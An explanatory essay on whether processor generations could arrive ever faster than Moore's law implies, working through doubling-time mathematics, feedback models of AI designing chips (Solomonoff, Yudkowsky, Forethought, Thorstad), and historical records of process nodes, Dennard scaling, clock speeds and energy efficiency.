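# Computing progress faster than Moore's law, and what accelerating processor generations would imply for AI timelines

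## The premise and the quantities it could refer to

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip, the tiny switches that make up its circuits, doubles about every two years at little added cost. This doubling has been the computer industry's best-known measure of progress for half a century. In a premise found in fiction and futurism, each generation of processors takes less time to arrive than the one before it, so computing outpaces Moore's law by a widening margin and advanced AI comes early.

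A processor generation here means a new chip design that replaces its predecessor. It may or may not use a new process node, which is a generation of manufacturing technology, such as the 3-nanometre process of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. The premise is about cadence, the interval between successive releases, and not the time one chip takes from first design to delivery. The two can differ because a company with three design teams working in parallel could release a chip every year even if each chip took three years.

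The premise appeals to people who work on AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, because many of them think that capability depends on computing resources. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, stated this link simply in *Three Observations* (2025): the intelligence of an AI model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. A logarithm rises by the same amount each time the underlying quantity doubles. If Altman is right, AI progresses at a steady pace when resources double on a fixed schedule, and speeds up only when the doubling time shrinks. This argument relies heavily on a loose relation, since Altman gave no unit of intelligence and his list of resources includes data as well as computation. He also saw no reason for exponentially rising investment to stop soon, and that money can buy more chips even if new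 generations arrive no faster.

### Faster is not the same as accelerating

The doubling time of a quantity is the time it takes to double. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, however short, and makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart. When growth is accelerating, the doubling time shrinks and the line bends upward.

The three schedules in the table below start at a capacity of 1. In the last column, the first doubling takes 24 months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, with steady growth within each doubling. The 10 per cent figure is arbitrary.

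| Years elapsed | Constant 24-month doubling | Constant 12-month doubling | Doubling time shrinking from 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 4.4 |
| 6 | 8 | 64 | 10.5 |
| 8 | 16 | 256 | 29 |
| 10 | 32 | 1,024 | 96 |

The 12-month schedule is faster than Moore's law from the start, but its doubling time stays constant. The shrinking schedule keeps accelerating, yet after ten years it has reached less than a tenth of the 12-month figure. It catches up after about sixteen and a half years, and its doublings would become infinite in number by year twenty. If advanced AI needs roughly a thousand times today's computing, reaching that level would take twenty years under Moore's law, ten under the 12-month schedule and thirteen under the shrinking one.

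The widening margin in the premise is also weaker evidence of acceleration than it sounds, because any constant rate above Moore's law produces one. If two quantities start equal and one doubles every 12 months and the other every 24, the first is ahead by a factor of 2 after two years and 32 after ten, though neither growth rate changes. Showing acceleration requires measuring at least two successive doublings of the same quantity and finding that the second took less time than the first.

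### What Moore wrote, and where eighteen months came from

Moore's law has had more than one doubling time. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Gordon Moore, 1965) considered the number of components per chip at which each component costs least. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but eventually defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. Moore estimated that the cheapest number was 50 in 1965 and that it had been growing at "roughly a factor of two per year".

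According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew his line through only five points, from 1959 to 1964. He expected the rate to hold in the short term, "if not to increase", which leaves a little room for acceleration. He also expected it to stay nearly constant for at least ten years, and so projected 65,000 components in 1975, close to what sixteen annual doublings give from a single transistor in 1959.

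Ten years later, in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) split the roughly 65,000-fold increase since 1959 into its sources. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for a factor of about 32, which together make 640. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called circuit and device cleverness, mainly eliminating wasted space. He thought this cleverness could add at most another factor of four, so in the first official change to the law, he expected growth to slow by the end of the decade to "a doubling every two years, rather than every year".

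The familiar 18-month figure did not come from Moore, who said in a 1997 interview, "I never said 18 months" (Scientific American, *Gordon E. Moore*). At a public event in September 2005, transcribed in Microprocessor Report (2005), the former Intel manager Dave House explained that a two-year doubling of transistors had allowed the *performance* of microprocessors to double about every 18 months. Intel promoted the performance figure to sell processors, and people then repeated it as if it applied to transistors. Moore, on the same stage, agreed and gave House the credit. House's account is better informed than Tom Halfhill's earlier guess, in Microprocessor Report (2004), that people had split the difference between Moore's 12 months and his 24.

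A six-month difference in doubling time compounds over decades. Starting from 50 transistors in 1965, Halfhill calculated how many a chip would have in 2004 under each version of Moore's law. Doubling every 24 months gives 37 million, every 18 months 3.3 billion, and every 12 months 27.4 trillion. Intel's Pentium M had 170 million at the time, and its largest Itanium 2 had 592 million.

Informed people disagreed about whether the doubling time was getting shorter or longer. Halfhill reported a proposal from Dave Epstein, a member of his publication's editorial board, that reverses the premise. It starts with a doubling time of 12 months in 1970 and adds six months every decade. Halfhill conceded that it did not quite fit the data. Nine months later, Moore told the 2005 audience that doubling had run closer to 21 months than to 24 and that recently, "if anything, it's accelerated". He was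 answering a question from the floor and gave no figures for the recent period, so the remark is little more than a lead to check against the chip records.

### Five things that people call computing power

House's customers confused two quantities. The phrase "computing power" covers at least five, and the premise could be about any of them.

Transistor density is the number of transistors in a given area of silicon. Moore's law describes a similar quantity, the number of transistors per chip, which a manufacturer can also raise by making the chip bigger, as Moore's factor of 20 for chip area shows.

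The speed of one processor is the number of operations a single chip performs per second. It depends on the clock frequency, which is the rate at which the chip steps through its work, and on how much the chip does at each step. AI accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs and Google's TPUs built for the parallel arithmetic of machine learning, get their speed mostly from performing many operations at each step.

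Buyers care more about price-performance, the operations per second that one dollar of hardware buys. A new chip with twice the speed at twice the price has the same price-performance as the old one.

Training compute belongs to an AI model and not to a chip. It is the total number of operations that go into training one model, and the unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. The totals are so large that researchers usually compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Training compute depends on how fast the chips are, but also on how many of them a developer uses and for how long. (For the stock of hardware itself, analysts often convert a mixed collection of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 accelerators that would supply the same capacity.)

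Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference year. A method is more algorithmically efficient if it needs less compute to reach a fixed level of performance. If researchers find a way to get the same result with a quarter of the operations, a training run of a given size has four times as much effective compute as before.

These quantities can grow at very different rates. For example, a hypothetical laboratory trains one model on 1,000 chips for 30 days and, two years later, another on 4,000 chips of the same type for 60 days. Its training compute has grown eightfold, doubling every eight months. If its researchers have also halved the compute their method needs, effective compute has grown sixteenfold, doubling every six months. The density, speed and price of the chips have not changed over those two years, but someone who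 saw only the two models could easily conclude that processors were improving faster than Moore's law.

In 2004, some commentators made a similar mistake in the opposite direction, concluding that Moore's law was close to death after Intel retreated from ever higher clock frequencies for its Pentium 4 processors and power consumption became a growing problem. Halfhill pointed out in Microprocessor Report that the law describes how many components fit on a chip, and he saw every reason to expect that processors with several cores (processing units on one chip) would keep adding transistors. The claim that the old rate of progress was over was fair for clock frequency but wrong for transistor counts.

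### Two real statements that resemble the premise

In January 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the AI chip designer Nvidia, gave a keynote at the CES trade show in Las Vegas and repeated its central claim in an interview with the news site TechCrunch: "Our systems are progressing way faster than Moore's Law," as TechSpot reported. His evidence was Nvidia's latest data-centre superchip, a module that combines several processors. The company claims it is more than 30 times faster than earlier hardware at AI inference, which means running a finished model rather than training it.

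The quantity is therefore the speed of a whole system on one kind of work, rather than a measure of transistors or price. The figure also comes from the company selling the system. Even if the figure is accurate, comparing two pieces of hardware gives only one growth rate, so we cannot use it to tell whether the rate is rising or whether Nvidia's generations are arriving at shorter intervals.

Huang used a stronger phrase in a conversation with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO*, he described the pace of AI as "easily Moore's law squared" and put Moore's law itself at about 100-fold over a decade. That matches House's 18-month doubling time for performance, while Moore's two-year doubling gives 32-fold. Huang may not have meant the squaring as arithmetic. If he did, the pace would be 10,000-fold in ten years, or a doubling about every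 nine months. That is half of House's doubling time, but it is still constant.

Altman's statement comes from the same post as his remark about logarithms, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog on 9 February. Altman wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, whereas Moore's law changed the world at "2x every 18 months". His example was the price per token, the small unit of text by which developers pay for language models. He wrote that this price fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024.

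Altman described the price customers pay, and none of the five quantities matches it exactly. Price-performance is the closest, but the price of a token can also fall because the model is smaller, the software runs it more efficiently or the seller accepts a thinner margin. Token prices don't show how much compute goes into training the next model. A tenfold fall every year is again a constant rate, equivalent to the price halving every 3.6 months. The price in his example fell faster than that, since about a year and a half at that rate would give only about a 30-fold fall, but one pair of models is too little evidence to establish that price falls are speeding up.

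TechRadar objected that Altman had got Moore's law wrong because the doubling takes two years, a correction that makes his contrast larger. The choice of doubling time matters more when the claimed lead is small. TechSpot, reporting Huang, described Moore's law as a doubling roughly every year, while The Decoder gave 18 to 24 months. Hardware that improved 100-fold in a decade would be three times ahead of Moore's law by TechRadar's version, level with it by Altman's 18-month version and ten times behind it by TechSpot's.

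## The mathematics of generations that keep getting shorter

The shrinking schedule in the previous section runs off to infinity in year twenty because its doubling times form a geometric series, a sum in which each term is a fixed multiple of the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes a time T and each later doubling takes r times as long as the last. The doublings then take T, rT, r²T and so on. Call the total S. Multiplying every term by r gives the same list without its first term, so rS = S − T, and rearranging gives

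S = T / (1 − r)

as long as r is below 1. With T at 24 months and r at 0.5, the total is 48 months, so an unlimited number of doublings fits into four years. With r at 0.9 it is 240 months, or 20 years.

The first n doublings take T(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r). Ten doublings multiply the starting quantity by about 1,000, and the table shows how long they take when the first lasts 24 months.

| r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings | Time for unlimited doublings |
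|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 days | 4.0 years | 4 years |
| 0.9 | 9.3 months | 13.0 years | 20 years |
| 0.95 | 15 months | 16.1 years | 40 years |
| 0.99 | 22 months | 19.1 years | 200 years |
| 1 | 24 months | 20 years | never |
| 1.1 | 57 months | 31.9 years | never |

Any constant r below 1 leads to infinity in a finite time, so the infinity is a poor guide to how much the acceleration matters. At r = 0.99 it is 200 years away, and the first thousandfold increase comes less than a year earlier than it would at r = 1. No physical quantity can double forever, so r can stay below 1 only for a while before it rises to 1 or above.

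Doubling times can also shrink forever without producing an infinity. If the first doubling takes T, the second T/2, the third T/3 and so on, the total time grows without limit, so capacity is finite at every date. With T at 24 months, this schedule completes ten doublings in under six years, much faster than with r = 0.9.

Each term in the series is a doubling, whereas the premise is about processor generations. Shorter generations speed up progress only if each one keeps most of its old gain. If a chipmaker used to double its processors' speed every 24 months and now improves it by 41 per cent every 12, its generations are half as long, but two gains of 41 per cent make one doubling, so the doubling time is still 24 months.

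### Why computers might speed up their own improvement

The usual explanation for an r below 1 is feedback: computers help to design computers, so better computers shorten the wait for the next ones. A simple equation for this is

d(ln s)/dt = k·s^p

where s is computing speed, measured so that it starts at 1. The left side is the proportional growth rate. The constant k sets that rate at the start, and p determines how much it changes as computers get faster. Each doubling of s multiplies the growth rate by 2^p, so the next doubling takes 2^(−p) times as long as the last. In other words, r = 2^(−p).

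When p is zero, r is 1 and the doubling time is constant, as in Moore's law. When p is above zero, doubling times shrink and s reaches infinity at time 1/(kp). A p of 1 gives r = 0.5, and a p of only about 0.15 gives r = 0.9. When p is below zero, computers keep improving but each doubling takes longer than the last. At p = −1, speed rises by the same absolute amount every year.

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff worked out an early version of the feedback in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He assumed that the computing power a dollar buys was doubling every four years, at a rate proportional to the size of the computer science community. Machines with the abilities of human scientists would enlarge that community. Once there were as many of these machines as human scientists, the doubling time would fall from four years to two, and as computing became cheaper, the same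 money would buy more machines.

Solomonoff's equations are dc/dt = R·x and d(ln x)/dt = A·c. Here x is computing power per dollar, c is the size of the whole research community relative to the human one, and R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. A is 0.173, which makes x double every four years when c is 1. At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy the equivalent of the entire human community. Solomonoff calculated that c reaches infinity after 4.6 years at R = 1, after 11.1 years at R = 0.1 and after 21.5 years at R = 0.01. Cutting spending a hundredfold therefore makes the time to infinity less than five times as long.

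This feedback is weaker than it looks. Combining the two equations shows that c eventually grows as the square root of x, because faster improvement leaves less time to buy machines at each price. In the simpler equation, p approaches a half and r approaches about 0.71.

Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, writing that infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid. He instead estimated growth of at least a factor of 100 over the 11 years. He was most worried about the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, since that had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He wrote that for technologies not yet discovered, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

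The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a stronger feedback in *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), where the artificial researchers become faster rather than more numerous. Computing speed doubles after every two years of work, as the researchers experience time. Two calendar years after AI reaches human level, its speed doubles. It can now do two years' work in one, so the next doubling takes a year, the one after that six months, and so on. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes this passage and calls the process a speed explosion. It is the case r = 0.5, or p = 1, and hence his figure of four years for an infinite number of generations. (The four years assume that the researchers keep their old processors until each doubling is complete. If they upgraded continuously, as in the equation, the infinity would come after 2.9 years.)

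Chalmers accepted that physics rules out the infinity, but he thought human brains were unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits on processing, so a speed explosion could still go very far. Yudkowsky soon became less attached to the scenario than his readers were. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote that it "does not describe a plausible situation". He saw no justification for extending the doubling forever, or for assuming that AIs would have exactly the abilities of human engineers. He also thought the scenario too pessimistic in one respect, because it counted gains in speed but not in intelligence.

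The more basic problem is that the speed explosion starts when human-level AI is already designing processors, so it cannot be the reason that advanced AI arrives early. To support the premise, a feedback would have to be strong while people still do most of the designing. Chalmers himself thought that software was the biggest bottleneck to AI and that hardware trends were a poor guide to when it would arrive.

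### Giving Intel's engineers computers from the future

Yudkowsky later tried to estimate how strong that feedback is. *Sustained Strong Recursion*, his 2008 post in a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson, addresses the claim that Moore's law already feeds back on itself because chip engineers use computers. He asked how much progress would slow if Intel's engineers could only use computers from 1998, and how much it would speed up if they had computers from 2018, in sealed boxes so that they could not copy the technology.

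His answer to both was "not all that much happens". The doubling time might change only from 18 months to 17 or 19, because Intel probably spent far less on computers than on salaries and factories, and computing did not hold its engineers back.

This guess implies that p is about 0.012, if nothing else changes. Ten years at 18 months per doubling makes computers about 100 times faster, and under the guess that gain cuts the doubling time only from 18 months to 17. Each doubling is then less than 1 per cent shorter than the last. Starting from a 24-month doubling, ten doublings would finish about nine months ahead of the twenty years they would take under Moore's law. Feedback this weak still meets the premise that generations keep getting shorter, but it makes almost no difference to when anything arrives.

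Yudkowsky contrasted this with engineers who are software running on the chips they design. Giving them chips six doublings ahead would make progress 64 times faster in calendar time. He compared ordinary engineers to a saver who buys one bond and spends the interest, earning a return that never compounds.

Yudkowsky had never worked at Intel, and a commenter told him he was wrong about the 1998 machines. Engineers must simulate modern processors before making them, and the commenter thought the processors were too complex to simulate on ten-year-old hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would pay to link many old machines together, though he conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be harder. The objection is a good one, but it addresses only half of the thought experiment. Even if engineers can't work without today's computers, they may gain little from future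 ones, and the premise depends on how much they gain.

Tim Tyler, the commenter to whom Yudkowsky had attributed the original claim, did not expect a large change either, but he called the calculation "the wrong sum". In his view, machines and culture gradually increase what people can do, and the improvements accumulate over generations. If he is right, swapping the engineers' computers while holding their knowledge fixed would miss much of the feedback. He did not estimate how large that feedback is.

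Hanson pointed out in reply that growth factors can encourage one another in a loop without necessarily producing accelerating growth. He also called Yudkowsky's model "extremely stark" because it left out things that even the simplest standard models of economic growth include. Yudkowsky answered that he had never claimed every such loop accelerates. With poor enough returns, a process that feeds on its own output can be slower than one that does not, or stall completely. The two agreed more on this point than the tone of their exchange suggests, and the size and even the sign of p remained an empirical question.

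### The rising cost of each doubling

The most useful evidence is the amount of research behind Moore's law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the product of the effective number of researchers and their research productivity, meaning the growth rate that each researcher supports. For chips, the growth rate was the steady doubling of density. The paper estimates the number of researchers by dividing semiconductor firms' total spending on research and development by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so equipment and materials also count as "researchers". The blog Nintil describes this approach as taking the optimistic view that progress has continued as usual and calculating what that progress cost.

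Bloom and colleagues found that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) gives the period as 1971 to 2014, which is 21.5 doublings at one every two years. Research productivity fell by a factor of 18 over that period, or about 13 per cent with each doubling.

With a constant number of researchers, each doubling would have taken about 14 per cent longer than the last, and p would have been about −0.19. If the first doubling took 24 months, ten doublings would have taken 39 years rather than 20. The doubling time in Moore's law stayed roughly constant only because the industry increased its research effort, by about 7 per cent a year on these figures.

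The estimate is rough because it depends on which firms' spending counts as semiconductor research and assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much research. If teams in large research efforts duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results, part of the eighteenfold rise comes from crowding, and p is closer to zero. But it is hard to imagine an error large enough to make p positive, since research would need to have become easier while the effort put into it rose eighteenfold.

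Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the study, presents the result as unsurprising. It uses a figure of 25 times as many researchers over 25 doublings, which made chips about 32 million times denser. It questions treating exponential growth as normal and calling the research "harder" when a doubling from so high a level needs 25 times the effort. Its numbers also give a p of −0.19, so the dispute is over the word "harder" and doesn't change the result of the equation.

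Suppose that doubling computer speed multiplies research output by 2^a. With a constant number of researchers, the two effects combine to give p = a − 0.19. Yudkowsky's guess about Intel makes a roughly 0.012 and p about −0.18, so without more researchers chip generations get longer. If the researchers are AIs running on the chips they design, a is 1 and p is about 0.81. Doubling times would then shrink by 43 per cent each time, and the infinity would come after 4.7 years instead of 4. AI systems that do part of the design work would fall between these cases, and would have to raise a above 0.19 to shorten the generations without more researchers.

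Doubling times could also shrink without feedback if research budgets grew fast enough. On Bloom and colleagues' figures, holding the doubling time constant takes about 14 per cent more researchers for each doubling. Cutting it by 10 per cent each time would take 27 per cent more for each doubling, or about 11 times as many after ten doublings. Similarly, human progress sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while its processors, human brains, ran no faster, according to a contributor to *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, an exchange about the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge's prediction of runaway progress.

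### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad makes five objections to the growth required for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Some of these objections apply to chips more strongly than others do.

Sustained accelerating growth is rare, and he thinks anyone who predicts it needs a great deal of evidence. His cautionary example is world population, which grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century. A well-known model from 1960 projected an infinite population by 2026, but forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

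He next discusses the falling productivity of research, with Moore's law as his main example. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. He argues that replacing human researchers with artificial ones doesn't help, because the difficulty lies in the problem and not in the researcher.

People who expect acceleration can accept all of this and reply that research output matters too. If output rises faster than difficulty, doublings speed up even though each one is harder than the last, as happens in the equation when a is above 0.19. Thorstad acknowledges that many models of explosive growth already include declining research productivity. His objection is therefore strong against the premise that human engineers merely have better tools, but much weaker once AI does most of the research.

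Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware it runs on. He reports that in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in performance. If skill at designing chips behaved the same way, research output would rise by the same amount with every doubling. If the problems did not get harder, this could give the schedule of T, T/2, T/3 and so on, which accelerates but never reaches infinity. If each doubling also becomes 14 per cent harder, the doubling time falls from 24 months to a little under 8 by the seventh doubling and then starts to lengthen, because difficulty grows exponentially while research output grows only linearly.

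This objection applies to researchers who become more skilled, which the speed explosion does not require. A researcher running twice as fast can finish the same work in half the time without becoming more skilled, but only if everything else in the process also runs twice as fast. Thorstad's remaining objections, about bottlenecks and physical constraints, are most relevant to chips because of this requirement.

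Chipmaking needs energy and factories that cost billions of dollars, and transistors were already only about ten times as wide as an atom when Thorstad wrote. Yudkowsky argued that fast researchers get through research obstacles quickly. If chips stagnate until someone has done ten years of thinking, researchers running 100 times faster will need only about five weeks. This works for problems that thinking can solve, but thinking faster does not build a factory or generate the electricity to run it.

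Thorstad's confidence seems to have changed slightly. In 2022 he called the growth assumptions "implausible", but in the version that *Philosophical Studies* accepted, he called them "undersupported". The later word is easier to defend because he mostly argues that evidence for sustained acceleration is missing.

### Steps with a fixed length

Thorstad illustrates bottlenecks with the example of an algorithm that can never become more than ten times faster because a tenth of its work can't go any faster, even though the rest can. Likewise, if part of each chip generation takes a fixed amount of calendar time, no generation can be shorter than that.

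A 24-month generation that doubles speed might consist of 12 months of design work and 12 months of manufacturing and testing that nobody can shorten. (These lengths are illustrative, and a later section covers the real ones.) If each doubling halves the design work, successive generations take 24, 18, 15 and 13.5 months, and the doubling time approaches 12 months but never falls below it. Ten doublings then take 12 years, compared with 4 if manufacturing and testing shortened at the same rate as design. If each doubling cuts the design work by only 10 per cent, ten doublings take 16.5 years instead of 13.

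Even if design took no time from the start, ten doublings would take ten years, because the fixed step sets a minimum doubling time. Once the generations are close to that minimum, growth is exponential again, twice as fast as Moore's law but no longer accelerating. On a logarithmic chart, the line would bend upward for a few years and then straighten. Someone who fitted a curve to the early years could easily predict, wrongly, that computing power would become infinite.

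Parallel design teams could still release processors more often than every 12 months, but each chip would take just as long to start speeding up design work. Designers cannot use a new chip until the factory delivers it, so overlapping projects have to rely on chips from one or more generations back. Yudkowsky's scenario has no such minimum delay because he assumed that robots, sensors and everything else used in chipmaking would speed up along with the researchers' minds. He noted that if physical work were the limiting resource, the equation should use the speed of sensors and manipulators.

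### Feedback through chip design and chip production

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes three kinds of feedback, in which AI could improve AI software, chip technology or chip production. Better software increases effective compute, so it could bring advanced AI closer without any change in the chips.

Feedback through chip technology is closest to the premise. AI systems design better chips, the chips run more AI systems or run them faster, and those systems design the next chips. Forethought expects one turn of this loop to take months, which is reasonable for a design that existing factories can make. An improvement that needs new manufacturing machines or a new factory takes longer and is limited by the fixed steps described above.

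Chip production is slower to respond, because AI and robots would have to build more factories and supply them with equipment and power. More factories produce more chips, so total computing can grow quickly even if each processor generation takes as long as before. More chips can run more artificial workers, who can build more factories. If a set of factories and robots took two years to build a copy of itself, production capacity would keep doubling every two years. The growth rate would rise only if each copy took less time to build than the one before.

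## Records of transistors and general-purpose processors

Chipmakers have produced enough generations of chips for us to check whether each arrived sooner than the last. Process nodes are the easiest to compare, since each should bring roughly the same improvement. In *Measuring Moore's Law* (2021), the economist Kenneth Flamm describes a standard node as one that cuts the smallest dimension a factory can reliably print by 30 per cent. A circuit element then has 0.7 times its old length and width, and so about half its old area, which allows about twice as many transistors to fit on the same silicon.

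### Intervals between process nodes

From the 1970s to the mid-1990s, a new node arrived about every three years, and then the interval fell to two. Flamm traces the change to a road map that the American research consortium Sematech sponsored in the early 1990s to speed up new manufacturing technology and help US chipmakers compete. A node needs new optics, materials, machines and design software at the same time, and the road map gave their suppliers a common target date.

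Intel left the memory-chip business in 1985, and by 1991 it was three years behind the memory makers in adopting new nodes. It caught up in 1997 by introducing a new node every two years while the rest of the industry took three. The nodes it introduced in those years therefore used technology that other companies already had.

Flamm also describes a feedback loop in which better computers help engineers design better chips. That loop already existed during the roughly twenty years when a new node arrived about every three years, yet the interval hardly changed. It shortened once, after companies had coordinated on a faster timetable. The roboticist Rodney Brooks describes similar coordination in memory chips in *The End of Moore's Law*. Every manufacturer knew when the market would expect the next size, and they even agreed on when to slow down a little. Because the interval between nodes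 is partly a convention, it is an imperfect measure of how fast the engineering is improving.

The table lists Intel's nodes from 2002. The density and cost figures come from a chart that Intel showed its shareholders in 2015.

| Node (nanometres) | First Intel product | Years since previous node | Density gain | Annual fall in cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 2002 | – | – | – |
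| 90 | 2004 | 2 | 1.6× | 18% |
| 65 | 2006 | 2 | 1.6× | 16% |
| 45 | 2008 | 2 | 1.6× | 15% |
| 32 | 2010 | 2 | 1.6× | 16% |
| 22 | 2012 | 2 | 1.6× | 14% |
| 14 | 2014 | 2 | 2.1× | 22% |
| 10 | late 2019 at the earliest (planned) | about 5 | – | – |

None of these intervals is shorter than the one before it. Most of the nodes also fell short of doubling density, mainly because the wiring between transistors had become more complex. If density increases 1.6 times per node, it doubles only every 35 months, even with a new node every 24 months. Flamm is puzzled that the gain is identical for five nodes in a row and suspects that Intel used a long-run trend instead of measurements. The 14-nanometre node did better, but the next one took about five years. To keep density doubling every two years, a node that took five years would have to fit 5.7 times as many transistors into the same area.

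By January 2016, Intel's chief financial officer had extended the period over which the company writes off factory equipment from four years to five, citing the slower cadence of new nodes as a reason. Paul McLellan (2016), in *Moore's Law from 50,000 Feet*, took this as a better guide to Intel's real view than its public statements, since the company had insisted for years that nothing was slowing down.

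Intervals at other manufacturers are harder to interpret because a node's name no longer guarantees a fixed improvement, so a company can shorten its intervals by giving new names to smaller steps. TSMC was reportedly making 10-nanometre chips in volume for Apple by early 2017, well before Intel, but according to Flamm, many people in the industry believed that TSMC's node was only half a step beyond Intel's previous node.

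Customers don't always want the next node either. Nvidia and AMD skipped the 20-nanometre generation and kept their graphics processors on the same node from 2011 to 2016. Many companies that outsource their chip manufacturing complained that transistors cost more at 20 nanometres than before, and a Samsung marketing director said the same of 14 nanometres. Density gains at a higher cost per transistor satisfy only half of Moore's law, which also predicts cheaper transistors. The time between nodes was still increasing in January 2026.

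Memory chip generations became shorter even as progress slowed. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (Rieber, 2014) quotes the textbook authors John Hennessy and David Patterson on DRAM, the main memory of most computers. For 20 years, manufacturers brought out a chip with four times the capacity every three years. From 1998, they brought out one with twice the capacity every two years. Each generation was a year shorter, but the doubling time had lengthened from 18 months to 24. Capacity then doubled only once between 2006 and 2010.

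### Dennard scaling and the end of rising clock speeds

Until the early 2000s, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974. A switching transistor uses power in proportion to C·V²·f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency.

Suppose a new node reduces every length to 0.7 of its old value. Capacitance falls by the same factor, and engineers lower the voltage to 0.7 as well to keep the electric field inside the transistor constant. Signals take 0.7 times as long to cross the circuit, so the clock can run about 1.43 times as fast. The power per transistor is then 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43, or 0.49 of what it was. Since the transistor also takes up 0.49 of its old area, each square millimetre produces as much heat as before. Dennard scaling therefore gave chip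 designers twice as many transistors in the same area and a clock over 40 per cent faster, without extra heat.

This depends on the voltage falling at every node. The threshold voltage at which a transistor turns on has to fall along with the supply voltage, but as the threshold falls, the current that leaks through the transistor when it is off rises exponentially. By about 2005, the leakage was so large that engineers could no longer lower the voltage in step with transistor size. The table shows what one more node does in each case.

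| Change from one node to the next | Voltage falls | Voltage fixed, clock rises | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area per transistor | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock frequency | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.49 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 2.04 | 1.43 |

With the voltage fixed, raising clock speeds as before would have doubled the heat per square millimetre at every node. Chipmakers could not remove that much heat without expensive cooling, so clock speeds stalled around 2004. Intel shipped nothing above 4 gigahertz for more than a decade after that. IBM reached 5.5 gigahertz in 2012 with a specially cooled mainframe processor, but its next mainframe processors were slower.

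In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the futurist Ray Kurzweil used a 2002 industry road map to project rising clock speeds out to 2016. Rieber points out that actual speeds fell well short.

Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several cores on each chip instead. This helps only with work that programmers can divide between the cores. Heat per unit of area also rises by 43 per cent at each node even if the clock stays the same (last column of the table), so eventually a chip cannot run all its cores at full speed. Engineers call the part that has to stay off "dark silicon". Flamm cited a projection that it would reach half of the chip by 2018.

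### Performance and energy use

Flamm measured the effect on Intel's desktop processors with the SPEC benchmarks, a standard set of programs that includes compilers, video compression and scientific simulations. From 1995 to 2000, processor speed on a single integer task rose by 58 per cent a year, doubling every 18 months. That agrees with the figure Dave House gave for microprocessor performance. Growth fell to 33 per cent a year from late 2000 to 2004, a doubling every 29 months, and to 17 per cent from 2005 to 2016, a doubling every 53 months. Growth in the speed of calculations on fractional numbers fell less, from 64 per cent a year to about 25.

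These benchmarks run one task at a time, so additional cores do little to raise their scores. SPEC has another version that runs many copies of a task at once, but growth on that measure also fell, from 62–72 per cent a year in the late 1990s to about 25 per cent after 2005. The slowdown came later for servers, which benefit more from extra cores. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that performance on many simultaneous tasks kept growing at its earlier pace until about 2015. But on every benchmark they used, performance has risen more slowly than Moore's law in every period since 1998.

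Intel's release schedule in those years fits the premise poorly. Under the "tick-tock" model, which the company named in 2007, it moved its existing processor design to a new node one year and released a new design on the same node the next. A new processor generation therefore arrived every year and a new node every two years, but single-task integer speed rose by only 17 per cent a year. Intel acknowledged the end of tick-tock in its 2016 annual report.

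Once heat limits a processor, its speed can rise only as fast as the number of computations it performs per joule. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey found that this number doubled about every 1.57 years for roughly half a century. He and Samuel Naffziger re-examined the data in 2016 and found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years after 2000. Computations per joule grow 83-fold in a decade at the earlier rate, compared with 14-fold at the later one. The later rate is about 31 per cent a year, not far above Intel's 25 per cent with all cores in use.

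Some products improved much faster. AMD made its mobile processors 31.7 times more efficient between 2014 and 2020, which is a doubling every 1.2 years. Koomey reviewed the company's data and agreed that it had beaten its target of a 25-fold improvement. However, this rate covers a single product line that AMD had chosen to improve.

### Two centuries of prices

Records of the price of computing begin long before processors existed. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) estimates the cost of a unit of computing power, including the machine and its operation, from manual arithmetic in 1850 to the computers of 2006. Adjusted for inflation, this cost fell by a factor of about seven trillion. Coyle and Hampton extended this approach to 2022, using SPEC scores and the prices of processors rather than whole computers.

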